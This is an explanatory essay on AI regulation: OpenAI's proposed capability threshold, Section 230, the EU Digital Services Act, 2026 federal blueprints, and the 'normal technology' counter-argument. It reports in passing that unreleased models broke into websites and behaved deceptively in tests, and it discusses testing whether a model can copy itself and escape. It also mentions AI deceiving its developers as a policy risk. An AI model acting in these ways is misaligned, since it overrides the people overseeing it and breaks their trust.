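# Can Today's AI Be Regulated Like Earlier Internet Technologies, and Where Should a Capability Threshold for Stricter Rules Sit?

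## The 2023 claim and how internet technologies are regulated

A capability threshold is a level of ability above which stricter rules apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) system or its developer. A developer whose system falls below the threshold answers to the same law as anyone who runs a website or sells an app, while one whose system exceeds it might need a government licence or have to open the system to outside auditors. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is one early proposal for such a threshold. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three founders of the company behind ChatGPT, published the short post on 22 May 2023, when OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-4, released about two months earlier.

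Most of the post is about AI systems that did not yet exist. The three founders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. The Decoder, a news site, noted that they did not define the term further. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps through a single project set up by governments or an agreed yearly limit on capability growth, and they wanted research on making superintelligence safe.

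Their main proposal for regulation was an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It could inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would deal with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies could first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

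### What OpenAI claimed about weaker systems

Under the heading "What's not in scope", Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed less powerful AI. Their three-sentence passage contains three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

One is a comparison of risk. The founders wrote that the systems of May 2023 carried risks, but that these "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies", and they thought "society's likely approaches" suitable for dealing with them. The word "feel" makes the claim tentative, and they named no internet technology and gave no figures. They also made two separate judgements, that the amount of risk is similar and that the usual legal tools suit it. The second doesn't follow from the first. Two technologies can do the same average harm per year, one through a million small frauds and the other through a rare disaster, and lawsuits are a far better remedy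 for the frauds than for the disaster.

The founders also wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without the kind of regulation proposed for superintelligence, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The passage does not exempt anyone from ordinary law, and earlier in the post the founders wrote that the risks of current AI need mitigating too.

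The remaining claim is that applying similar standards to far less powerful technology would "water down the focus" on the systems OpenAI worried about, which would have power beyond any technology yet created. A reader can accept this and still reject the comparison with the internet. For example, someone might believe that chatbots already do more damage than social media and still think that an inspectorate for superintelligence should spend no time on chatbots.

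OpenAI's post compares only the models of May 2023 to earlier internet technologies, but its exemption covers every model below a threshold that might be far above them. OpenAI offered no judgement of risk for the models in between. Those models were hypothetical in 2023, but as of December 2026 developers have built models far stronger than GPT-4. Readers can't tell from the post whether these fall above or below the threshold, because it doesn't specify one through a number, a test or an example of a system that would cross it.

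The founders came closest to defining the threshold in a parenthesis: the international authority would cover any effort above a certain "capability (or resources like compute) threshold". They added that tracking compute and energy use could go a long way towards making the idea workable. Compute here means the calculation used to build a model, which an inspector can count, although people's concern is with capability. OpenAI has since kept to the general principle, calling in *AI progress and recommendations* for public oversight "commensurate with capabilities".

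### How developers make a model

A model like GPT-4 is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training, and engineers do not choose them by hand. The model produces an output, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

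The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data from across the internet. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model means predicting text it has not seen. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

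Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, such as a large set of medical images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. The developer then builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Each time somebody asks it a question, the trained model runs again and uses more compute, called inference compute.

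Training compute is the total number of elementary calculations in training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate this figure before training starts, without anyone having to examine what the model can do.

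Training compute is still only a proxy for capability. For about a decade, including when OpenAI wrote its parenthesis, advances in capability came largely from bigger training runs, so compute and capability rose together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time when they are used.

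The developer also has to decide what to release. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's servers, and users send in requests. Anybody can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Fully open-source releases also include the training data and code. Open weights let researchers examine a model and let people with little money adapt it, for example to a minority language, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the safeguards are much easier to remove, and nobody can recall the model. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual misusers, but copies elsewhere remain. The company can fix a dangerous flaw in a closed model for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, which users may not adopt.

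At the end of 2025, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. Where the threshold for OpenAI's exemption is set matters a good deal, because the exemption expressly covered open-source projects and someone may permanently release a model that falls just below the threshold.

### Society's usual approach to the internet

OpenAI did not spell out what "society's likely approaches" were, but the general pattern up to 2023 is fairly clear. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) opens by summarizing it as "Technology first, then regulation." Legislators around the world decided that a digital service should be liable only after an actual breach of law, for instance once it knew that it was hosting illegal material, and not merely for failing to foresee the harm. The same paper lists nuclear technology and human cloning as rare cases in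 which societies imposed obligations or outright bans before development. OpenAI drew on both patterns, comparing current AI to the internet and using nuclear inspection as its analogy for superintelligence.

The European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) is the plainest legal statement of the internet pattern. Under Article 4, member states may not make starting or running an online service subject to "prior authorisation or any other requirement having equivalent effect". A company can therefore open a search engine without first getting a regulator's approval, which it would need to sell a new medicine. The ban does not cover licensing schemes that don't specifically target online services, so an online bank still needs the licence that every bank needs. A state can also restrict a particular service from another member state to protect public health, security or consumers,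 if the measure is proportionate. The United States has no single article of this kind, but it also has no general licence for launching a website or an app.

General laws apply to a new service from the day it launches, even if no legislator has heard of it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever the product. Privacy law, most prominently the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, limits what a company may do with personal data. Breaking into another person's computer is a crime whichever program the intruder used. Under product liability law, a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries that a defective product causes.

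Section 230 of the Communications Act also gives American internet companies a protection that most industries lack, shielding online services from many lawsuits over what their users post. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists three conditions: the defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from somebody else. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the user but not the forum. Courts have dismissed claims of negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking on the same ground. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

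The immunity does not cover federal criminal prosecution, intellectual property claims, wiretapping law or certain sex trafficking claims. A service also loses it by materially contributing to what makes the content unlawful. Plaintiffs who argue that a company failed to warn them of a danger have had more success than those who attack it as a publisher, and claims of defective design have had mixed results. A company that loses the immunity is liable only if the plaintiff can show that it broke some other law.

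So in the United States, regulating AI "like other internet technologies" could mean less liability than ordinary law imposes, because Section 230 gives internet companies a protection that a toymaker doesn't have. OpenAI's comparison leaves open whether AI developers should have it too. The statute fits chatbots awkwardly, since it withholds protection from anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content, and a chatbot composes its own replies.

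The American baseline has also changed since 2023. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* on Techdirt, considers this a serious loss because the statute's real value lay in getting baseless cases thrown out at the start. Members of Congress keep proposing to narrow the statute further. One bill in Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* would let victims sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly host child sexual abuse material.

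The EU has gone further by putting standing duties on the biggest services. Its *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, creates a special tier for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *DSA* guidance lists the duties for this tier. A company has four months to comply after entering it. The company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including illegal content and effects on elections, children and mental health, and act to reduce them. It must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, share data with regulators, and let vetted researchers study the platform.

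The Commission named the first 17 platforms and two search engines on 25 April 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines* (2023). When OpenAI's post listed audits among the burdens that weaker AI systems should escape, less than four weeks later, EU law had already committed Facebook, YouTube, Google Search and 16 other services to a yearly audit. In Europe, treating an AI product like other internet technologies, at least a popular one, would therefore mean auditing it, which conflicts with the exemption OpenAI proposed.

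### Rules before release and rules after harm

A licence reverses the usual burden of proof. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) explains that an activity under a licensing system is unlawful until the applicant shows otherwise, which makes licensing and prohibition "two sides of the same coin". Under rules that act after harm, the activity is lawful until a victim or regulator shows that something went wrong.

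The advantages of waiting are that nobody has to predict which products will prove dangerous, small firms can enter a market without a compliance department, and courts decide on facts instead of forecasts. Waiting works tolerably when money can repair the harm, the victim can find the company responsible, and that company can pay and then fix the product. Most disputes over websites and apps roughly fit this description. The arguments for acting earlier start from cases that don't. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski for the view that early rules can prevent harms which lawsuits would only compensate. Scherer adds that limiting the damage from an AI system may be hard once it exists, but this difficulty doesn't make it harder to direct the system's development beforehand.

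Open-weight models are the clearest example of Scherer's point. A court can order a company to change a service that runs on the company's own servers. But if it orders a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model, the copies already on other people's machines will still work. A rule can therefore reach every copy of such a model only if it applies by the time the model is released.

Even advocates of licences have wanted them to be rare. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which appeared two months after OpenAI's post, reserves them for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. A government could require a deployment licence to release a model widely, or a development licence to build one. Deployment licences are closer to licensing in other high-risk fields. The case for development licences is that a deployment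 licence would come too late if someone stole or leaked a model before its release, and too late to cover companies' internal use and small trials, which begin well before any formal launch.

The timing also limits the possible triggers. The trigger for a development licence must be something the authorities can know before the model is finished, such as planned training compute. By deployment, testers can examine the model itself.

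The DSA sits somewhere between the two approaches. Its duties begin only once a service is large and last as long as it stays large. But Article 34 also requires the biggest services to assess risks before they deploy any new function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This rule applies before release, but it is mild because the company carries out the assessment itself and does not need permission to proceed. The 2000 directive's ban on prior authorisation remained in force alongside the DSA.

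The 45 million figure is a threshold based on reach. Prighter's *Recital 76*, a copy of the relevant passage in the DSA's preamble, equates it with 10% of the EU's population, reasoning that a service with so many users may have a disproportionate impact if it goes wrong. The figure has several advantages as a legal trigger. Companies count their users anyway, and must publish the number at least every six months. A service that stays under the line for a full year leaves the tier, and the Commission can revise the number. The Commission reviewed the threshold in November 2025 and found that it was working well, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, by the Polish regulator UKE.

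Reach is a sensible measure where harm grows with audience size, as it does with illegal posts or addictive design. It is a poor measure of other dangers. A single capable user could misuse a model that can help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack, and a model has no public users before its release, when a licence would have to take effect.

ChatGPT's designation under the DSA depended on its number of users, not its capability. It entered the DSA's top tier as a search engine on 31 August 2026, with duties that apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users in the EU at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold. A much weaker model with as many users would also have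 qualified, while a far more capable system with 40 million users would not.

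## The case for light rules below a high threshold

Supporters of two-tier AI regulation would sort systems by capability, not by number of users. They would leave most AI products under ordinary law and perhaps a few light duties, and reserve licences, audits or compulsory testing for the most capable systems. OpenAI is the best-known advocate, but much of the case doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a similar argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

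Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with new kinds of risk, such as AI systems that deceive their developers or enable large cyberattacks and biological weapons. They expect these risks to come from frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time. Such models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and only five to ten American firms make them. If the severe risks are concentrated in these models, a regulator can cover most of them by watching those few firms. Many of the harms people can do with weaker AI, including identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, are already crimes.

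Strict rules also burden small developers most, because some compliance costs vary little with company size. Suppose an audit costs $500,000. That is 0.05% of the budget for a billion-dollar training run, but half the money of a start-up that has raised $1 million. An open-source project may have no budget and no company to hold a licence.

Governments also have few technical experts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that broad regulation would divert them from the systems that most need attention. An agency with 50 skilled evaluators could assign ten to each of five developers. If it had to cover 500 developers, each evaluator would have to watch ten.

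Setting a high threshold is difficult because dangerous abilities don't stay at the frontier for long. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come ever closer to today's frontier (Lehane, 2026). If the threshold is a fixed level of ability, small firms and open projects will eventually cross it and face the costs of strict rules. If it rises with the frontier, a model that would have needed strict oversight in one year will escape it two years later with the same abilities.

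There is a decent argument for letting the threshold rise. Lehane cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before attackers widely have the same abilities. If defenders patch their software in that time, the same model is less dangerous when everybody has it. This is plausible for software flaws but seems less promising for a model that helps someone design a pathogen, since vaccines take much longer to make and distribute than patches.

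Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree with OpenAI about what should trigger stricter rules. They would identify large developers by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research, because experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They think regulation's main job, for now, is to answer these questions. An authority can't do that job well if it has to wait until a model shows a dangerous ability, and the ability is likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to assess. Their argument therefore supports exempting small firms but counts against exempting the largest laboratories until their models cross a high threshold.

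### Altman's Senate testimony

Altman presented OpenAI's version to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six days before the company's post. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", but did not say where that threshold was. He also wanted a broad range of experts to draft and update the safety standards.

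At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three reforms (transcript, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, for example to see whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

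Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a law should define what it covers. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest, though the number would have to change and might fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff asked which capabilities he meant, Altman said he would rather send a thoughtful answer later, but "in the spirit of just opining" he offered two examples, a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs" and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

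The persuasion example would make a poor legal test, because GPT-4 may already have met it. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had named the models' ability to manipulate and persuade as one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year, and Marcus had cited an unpublished study, *Interacting with Opinionated Language Models Changes Users' Views*. But Altman also told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today", so he presumably had much stronger persuasion in mind. A usable test would have to specify how strong, perhaps by comparing the model with a skilled human campaigner. The biological example is better, because so few people can make a new pathogen, but the test would still have to specify how much help a model must give to meet it, since a search engine also helps a little.

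Altman wanted some rules for the lower tier. He supported telling people when they are talking to an AI or looking at a generated image, and he said that less capable models could proceed under "a different framework". He also agreed with Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, that companies should publish their test results, and he called independent audits of those results "very important". Six days later, OpenAI's post listed audits among the burdens that should not apply to weaker systems. An audit of published accuracy figures is less burdensome than one that decides whether a company may release a model, but OpenAI did not make that distinction in Altman's remarks or in the post.

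Altman was more consistent about small developers. When Peter Welch of Vermont asked about the risks of a new agency, Altman said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He wanted to spare start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers a burden that only a company like OpenAI could handle, although he conceded that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model". He told Cory Booker of New Jersey that having few developers at the leading edge brought dangers but also the advantage of having fewer to watch.

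Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules keep out small competitors and do little for safety. Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency that lacked scientific expertise. That is a reason to give an agency few companies to watch, but even a narrow regime needs experts whom the government may struggle to hire.

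### The self-interest objection

A threshold above GPT-4 would have exempted everything OpenAI was selling from the stricter rules. The blog Jabberwocking attacked OpenAI's May 2023 post for this, reading it as an argument that the company's profitable products "should be entirely unregulated" while only technology 20 years away got any attention. "Entirely" is too strong, since ordinary law would still have applied, but OpenAI had indeed proposed a strict regime that excluded its own products.

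The objection gained substance the following month, when Perrigo (2023) revealed in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had worked to weaken the EU's planned AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. According to an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation*, OpenAI repeatedly told European officials in 2022 that they should not treat its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, as "high risk". That category carried duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. Several amendments that OpenAI proposed later appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

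In a white paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but added that people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways (eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose, not on those that build general-purpose systems. According to the International Business Times, a European Commission source recalled that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

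None of this shows that Altman was insincere in the Senate. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before the hearing, and it discussed GPT-3, which is weaker than GPT-4 and would fall below any high threshold. But the company's reasons did change. In Brussels it wanted whoever applies a model to a risky task to be responsible, and later, in Washington, it wanted that responsibility to rest with whoever builds a sufficiently capable model. Both principles exempted what OpenAI was selling at the time, which is the best evidence for the objection.

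OpenAI argued in 2023 that its products deserved the exemption. Altman told the senators that the benefits of its existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks", and that the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. A critic can object that OpenAI shouldn't be the judge of that. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because in 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory duties on the most capable models, including its own.

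OpenAI is also accused of nearly the opposite, wanting regulation in order to burden its competitors. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports this criticism of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The high threshold is a fairly good defence against it, since it would exempt smaller competitors from the stricter rules. Lehane adds that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules for managing severe risks, so public standards would reduce the concentration of power.

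Critics have a stronger case when they point to OpenAI's political conduct. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI on Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor is Brockman. The committee has opposed the congressional candidate Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety and transparency law. Calvin also accuses OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, while legislators were debating it. Lehane now lists both laws among those OpenAI has supported. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party" in the debate but that this is no reason to dismiss its proposals. That seems right, though OpenAI's interest is a good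 reason to read the details closely.

### From minimal burdens to mandatory testing

Two years after he called for a licensing agency, Altman returned to the Senate and, with three other technology executives, urged senators to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, describes this as a "notable shift in posture." Fortune (2025) drew the same contrast with 2023, though it noted that this hearing was about winning the race to dominate AI globally.

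OpenAI extended its exemption to much stronger models in *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025. It described one school of thought that sees AI as a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, for which conventional policy will work, and another that expects superintelligence to arrive at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI put AI "at around today's capability levels" in the normal category. It wanted most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of that technology to face minimal additional regulatory burdens, and no "50-state patchwork" of rules.

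The models of November 2025 were far more capable than GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in the same post that its systems could outperform the smartest humans in some intellectual competitions and seemed about 80% of the way to an AI researcher. As its products improved, the exemption it proposed had grown to cover more capable systems. Its proposal for the strict tier had also changed. OpenAI did not mention licences for superintelligence and doubted that "typical regulation" could do much about it. It suggested working closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries.

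Seven months later, OpenAI asked for binding rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law published on 2 June, reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems. Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, would conduct mandatory evaluations of the most capable models before public release. Large frontier developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, report critical safety incidents and protect unreleased model weights from theft.

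Under the blueprint, CAISI could only recommend changes, whereas the agency Altman described in 2023 could have revoked a company's licence. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even through lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI proposed these limits because it did not want a single gatekeeper or a process that discouraged gradual releases.

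In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, welcomes much of OpenAI's blueprint but asks what would happen if an evaluation came back "flashing red". He guesses that the government would act whether or not the law authorised it, and that the major laboratories would cooperate. If he is right, safety would depend on informal pressure rather than on the evaluation law. Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, approves of the design because testing by a civilian agency, mostly outside classified channels, is less likely to turn into a licensing system.

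In a June 2026 markup of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked what the plan would need to work. Its main complaint is that the plan depends on measurements and definitions that don't exist. Experts don't agree on how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, loss of control over an AI system, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it measures. The blueprint requires regular outside assessments of developers above "specified capability thresholds" but doesn't say what the thresholds are, and it attaches several duties to "severe risk" without defining the term. The institute compares this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, officials still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported.

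The institute also worries that the blueprint would have Congress override state laws on the same risks before the federal system works. Congress can do that in a single vote, while evaluation methods and a body of certified assessors would take years to build. Because a developer can proceed once the deadline passes, the evaluation would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to keep up with every frontier release. Anthropic's plan, which appeared eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

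OpenAI partly answers this concern in its blueprint. The company says it is offering guiding principles and expects policymakers, industry and technical experts to refine the details. Under its plan, CAISI would build up expertise before evaluations became mandatory, and federal law would override state laws only once the federal framework was "in place". This eases some of the worry about timing, if "in place" means working and not merely enacted. It doesn't help legislators specify which models the law covers. Leaving the details to experts is reasonable for test procedures, which will need constant revision, but the threshold determines who has any duties at all.

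In July 2026 OpenAI was still trying to keep state laws narrow. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) asked states to limit their laws to published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He argued that a patchwork of laws would divert money from safety, especially at start-ups.

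By 9 September Lehane was calling for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and endorsing four California bills. Of these, SB 813 would create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, and AB 1864 would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, but reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

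The fourth bill, SB 1119, doesn't fit the two-tier scheme. It would require independent audits, risk assessments and parental controls for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use. It would impose these duties because of the users' age, and a chatbot can harm a child without frontier abilities.

### Whether the argument worked as designed

OpenAI can fairly say that a two-tier system is supposed to add stricter rules as capabilities grow. In 2023 Altman told Hirono that licensing was for later, more powerful systems, and such systems have since arrived. In September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI was close to releasing Astra, the first model it had placed at its own "critical" level of cyber capability. At that level, company policy requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Lehane still wants frontier duties to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced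 laboratories" with the most capable systems. Even the November 2025 statement, which referred to "most developers" and "almost all deployments", left room for exceptions for the most capable systems.

But a threshold works as designed only if somebody states it before a model crosses it. OpenAI never stated one in its proposals for legislation. Lehane explains the change of September 2026 by citing Astra's capabilities, early evidence that AI is accelerating research, and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He does not say that a model has passed any of the tests Altman suggested in 2023, such as creating novel pathogens or copying itself onto other computers.

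Rising capability also can't explain why the strict tier became milder. If duties should grow with capability, the models of 2026 should face at least the revocable licence that Altman proposed in 2023, but the blueprint gave the evaluator no power to stop a release. The reason may be political, since Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to act after his first testimony, and that "it appears to be very hard to get Congress to do big things". A company might sensibly ask for the rules it thinks it can get, but proposals chosen that way are a poor guide to the level of capability at which models become dangerous.

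The record is therefore better evidence for the general principle that duties should increase with capability than for the claim that OpenAI had a specific threshold in mind. Astra's designation shows that the company can define capability levels and act on them when it does the assessment itself. A legal threshold is harder to define because a regulator has to be able to apply it to a developer that disagrees.

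## The case for ordinary law at every level of capability

Nobody has to agree on where a capability threshold lies if the law can do without one. The best-known argument that it can is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, that its economic effects will take decades, and that governments can handle its risks without drastic new powers. They don't mean that AI is minor, since their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. They apply the phrase to systems far more advanced than any that existed when they wrote, whereas OpenAI used it in November 2025 only for AI at around the level of that time.

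Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be regulated through ordinary law, in which they include the rules of each industry, such as federal supervision of medical devices and safety standards for aircraft. They credit licences with making self-driving cars safer. Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and the threat of losing theirs kept other companies in check. But those licences covered cars on public roads, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to licensing AI models themselves. They do support some duties on developers, such as transparency and reporting harmful incidents. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend new work, adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

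### Capability and power

A capability threshold rests on the assumption that more capable systems are more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from capability to catastrophe into two steps. A capable system gains power, meaning the ability to change its environment, and then people lose control of it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen, so they work on alignment, which means training a system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. A company can give a system access only to what its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. It can also monitor the system as it runs and add circuit breakers that stop it at a preset limit.

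If they are right, a capability threshold measures the wrong thing. A model can do little damage drafting a hospital's newsletter but could kill patients if the hospital let it set drug doses unsupervised. A rule about dosing systems would cover that danger whichever model the hospital used.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters here because Altman told the Senate that persuasion was one example of a capability that might trigger licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that subjects in existing tests of persuasion had little or nothing to lose. In one study, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Neither test shows much about whether a chatbot could talk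 somebody into a crime.

The two-step argument works well for a system that has only the access somebody gave it, but badly for hacking, which is the ability to gain access that nobody gave. For this one ability, capability and power are nearly the same thing, and least privilege is only as strong as the software that enforces it. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, describes several cases in which models that companies had not yet released broke into websites, or behaved deceptively or aggressively during tests. Narayanan still defended the general view in an October 2026 interview for The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

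### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to have time to adapt. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products from it, and people have to change how they work before the products matter much. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

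AI adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Such failures make hospitals cautious, and regulators can write rules while the technology spreads. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, for example, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading.

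The essay's figures on chatbots are from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI has improved greatly since then, but the essay's economic prediction has held up fairly well. The journalist Derek Thompson disputes the essay's position on safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) but agrees with its position on jobs. US unemployment was still below 5%, and even occupations that seemed vulnerable to automation were growing.

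Slow adoption gives much less protection against deliberate misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to Thompson, accepts this, noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. A criminal can use an AI system against a hospital on the day the system is released, even though the hospital may take ten years to trust it with patients. The case for ordinary law against misuse therefore has to rest on defences rather than slow adoption.

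### Safety in use

Phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password, is the authors' main example of misuse. The attacker may use AI to collect public information about an employee and then to write a friendly, persuasive message. Neither task is harmful in itself, and the second request doesn't show whether the message is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows its purpose. If developers made models refuse all such requests, they would block many honest users, and a determined attacker would reword the request. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they also work against phishing written without AI.

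Narayanan and Kapoor had made the general point a year earlier in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). If a model is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, no test of the model alone can show which side of a safety threshold it belongs on. For this reason, they considered policymakers' compute threshold of 10^26 operations rather arbitrary.

The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) argues that some precautions should apply to the model and others to the product or its use. That seems right, and the phishing example is unusually favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Millions of people have innocent reasons to ask for a persuasive email, while very few need instructions for making a virus more contagious. A developer can refuse the second request with little loss to the public. Open-weight models complicate the argument further because their developers cannot control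 the setting in which people use a downloaded copy.

### Resilience and restriction

The authors call their alternative resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. It combines preparation with recovery, and includes early warning systems, better-defended software, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They contrast it with nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control that here covers any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, including licences to build models and bans on open-weight releases.

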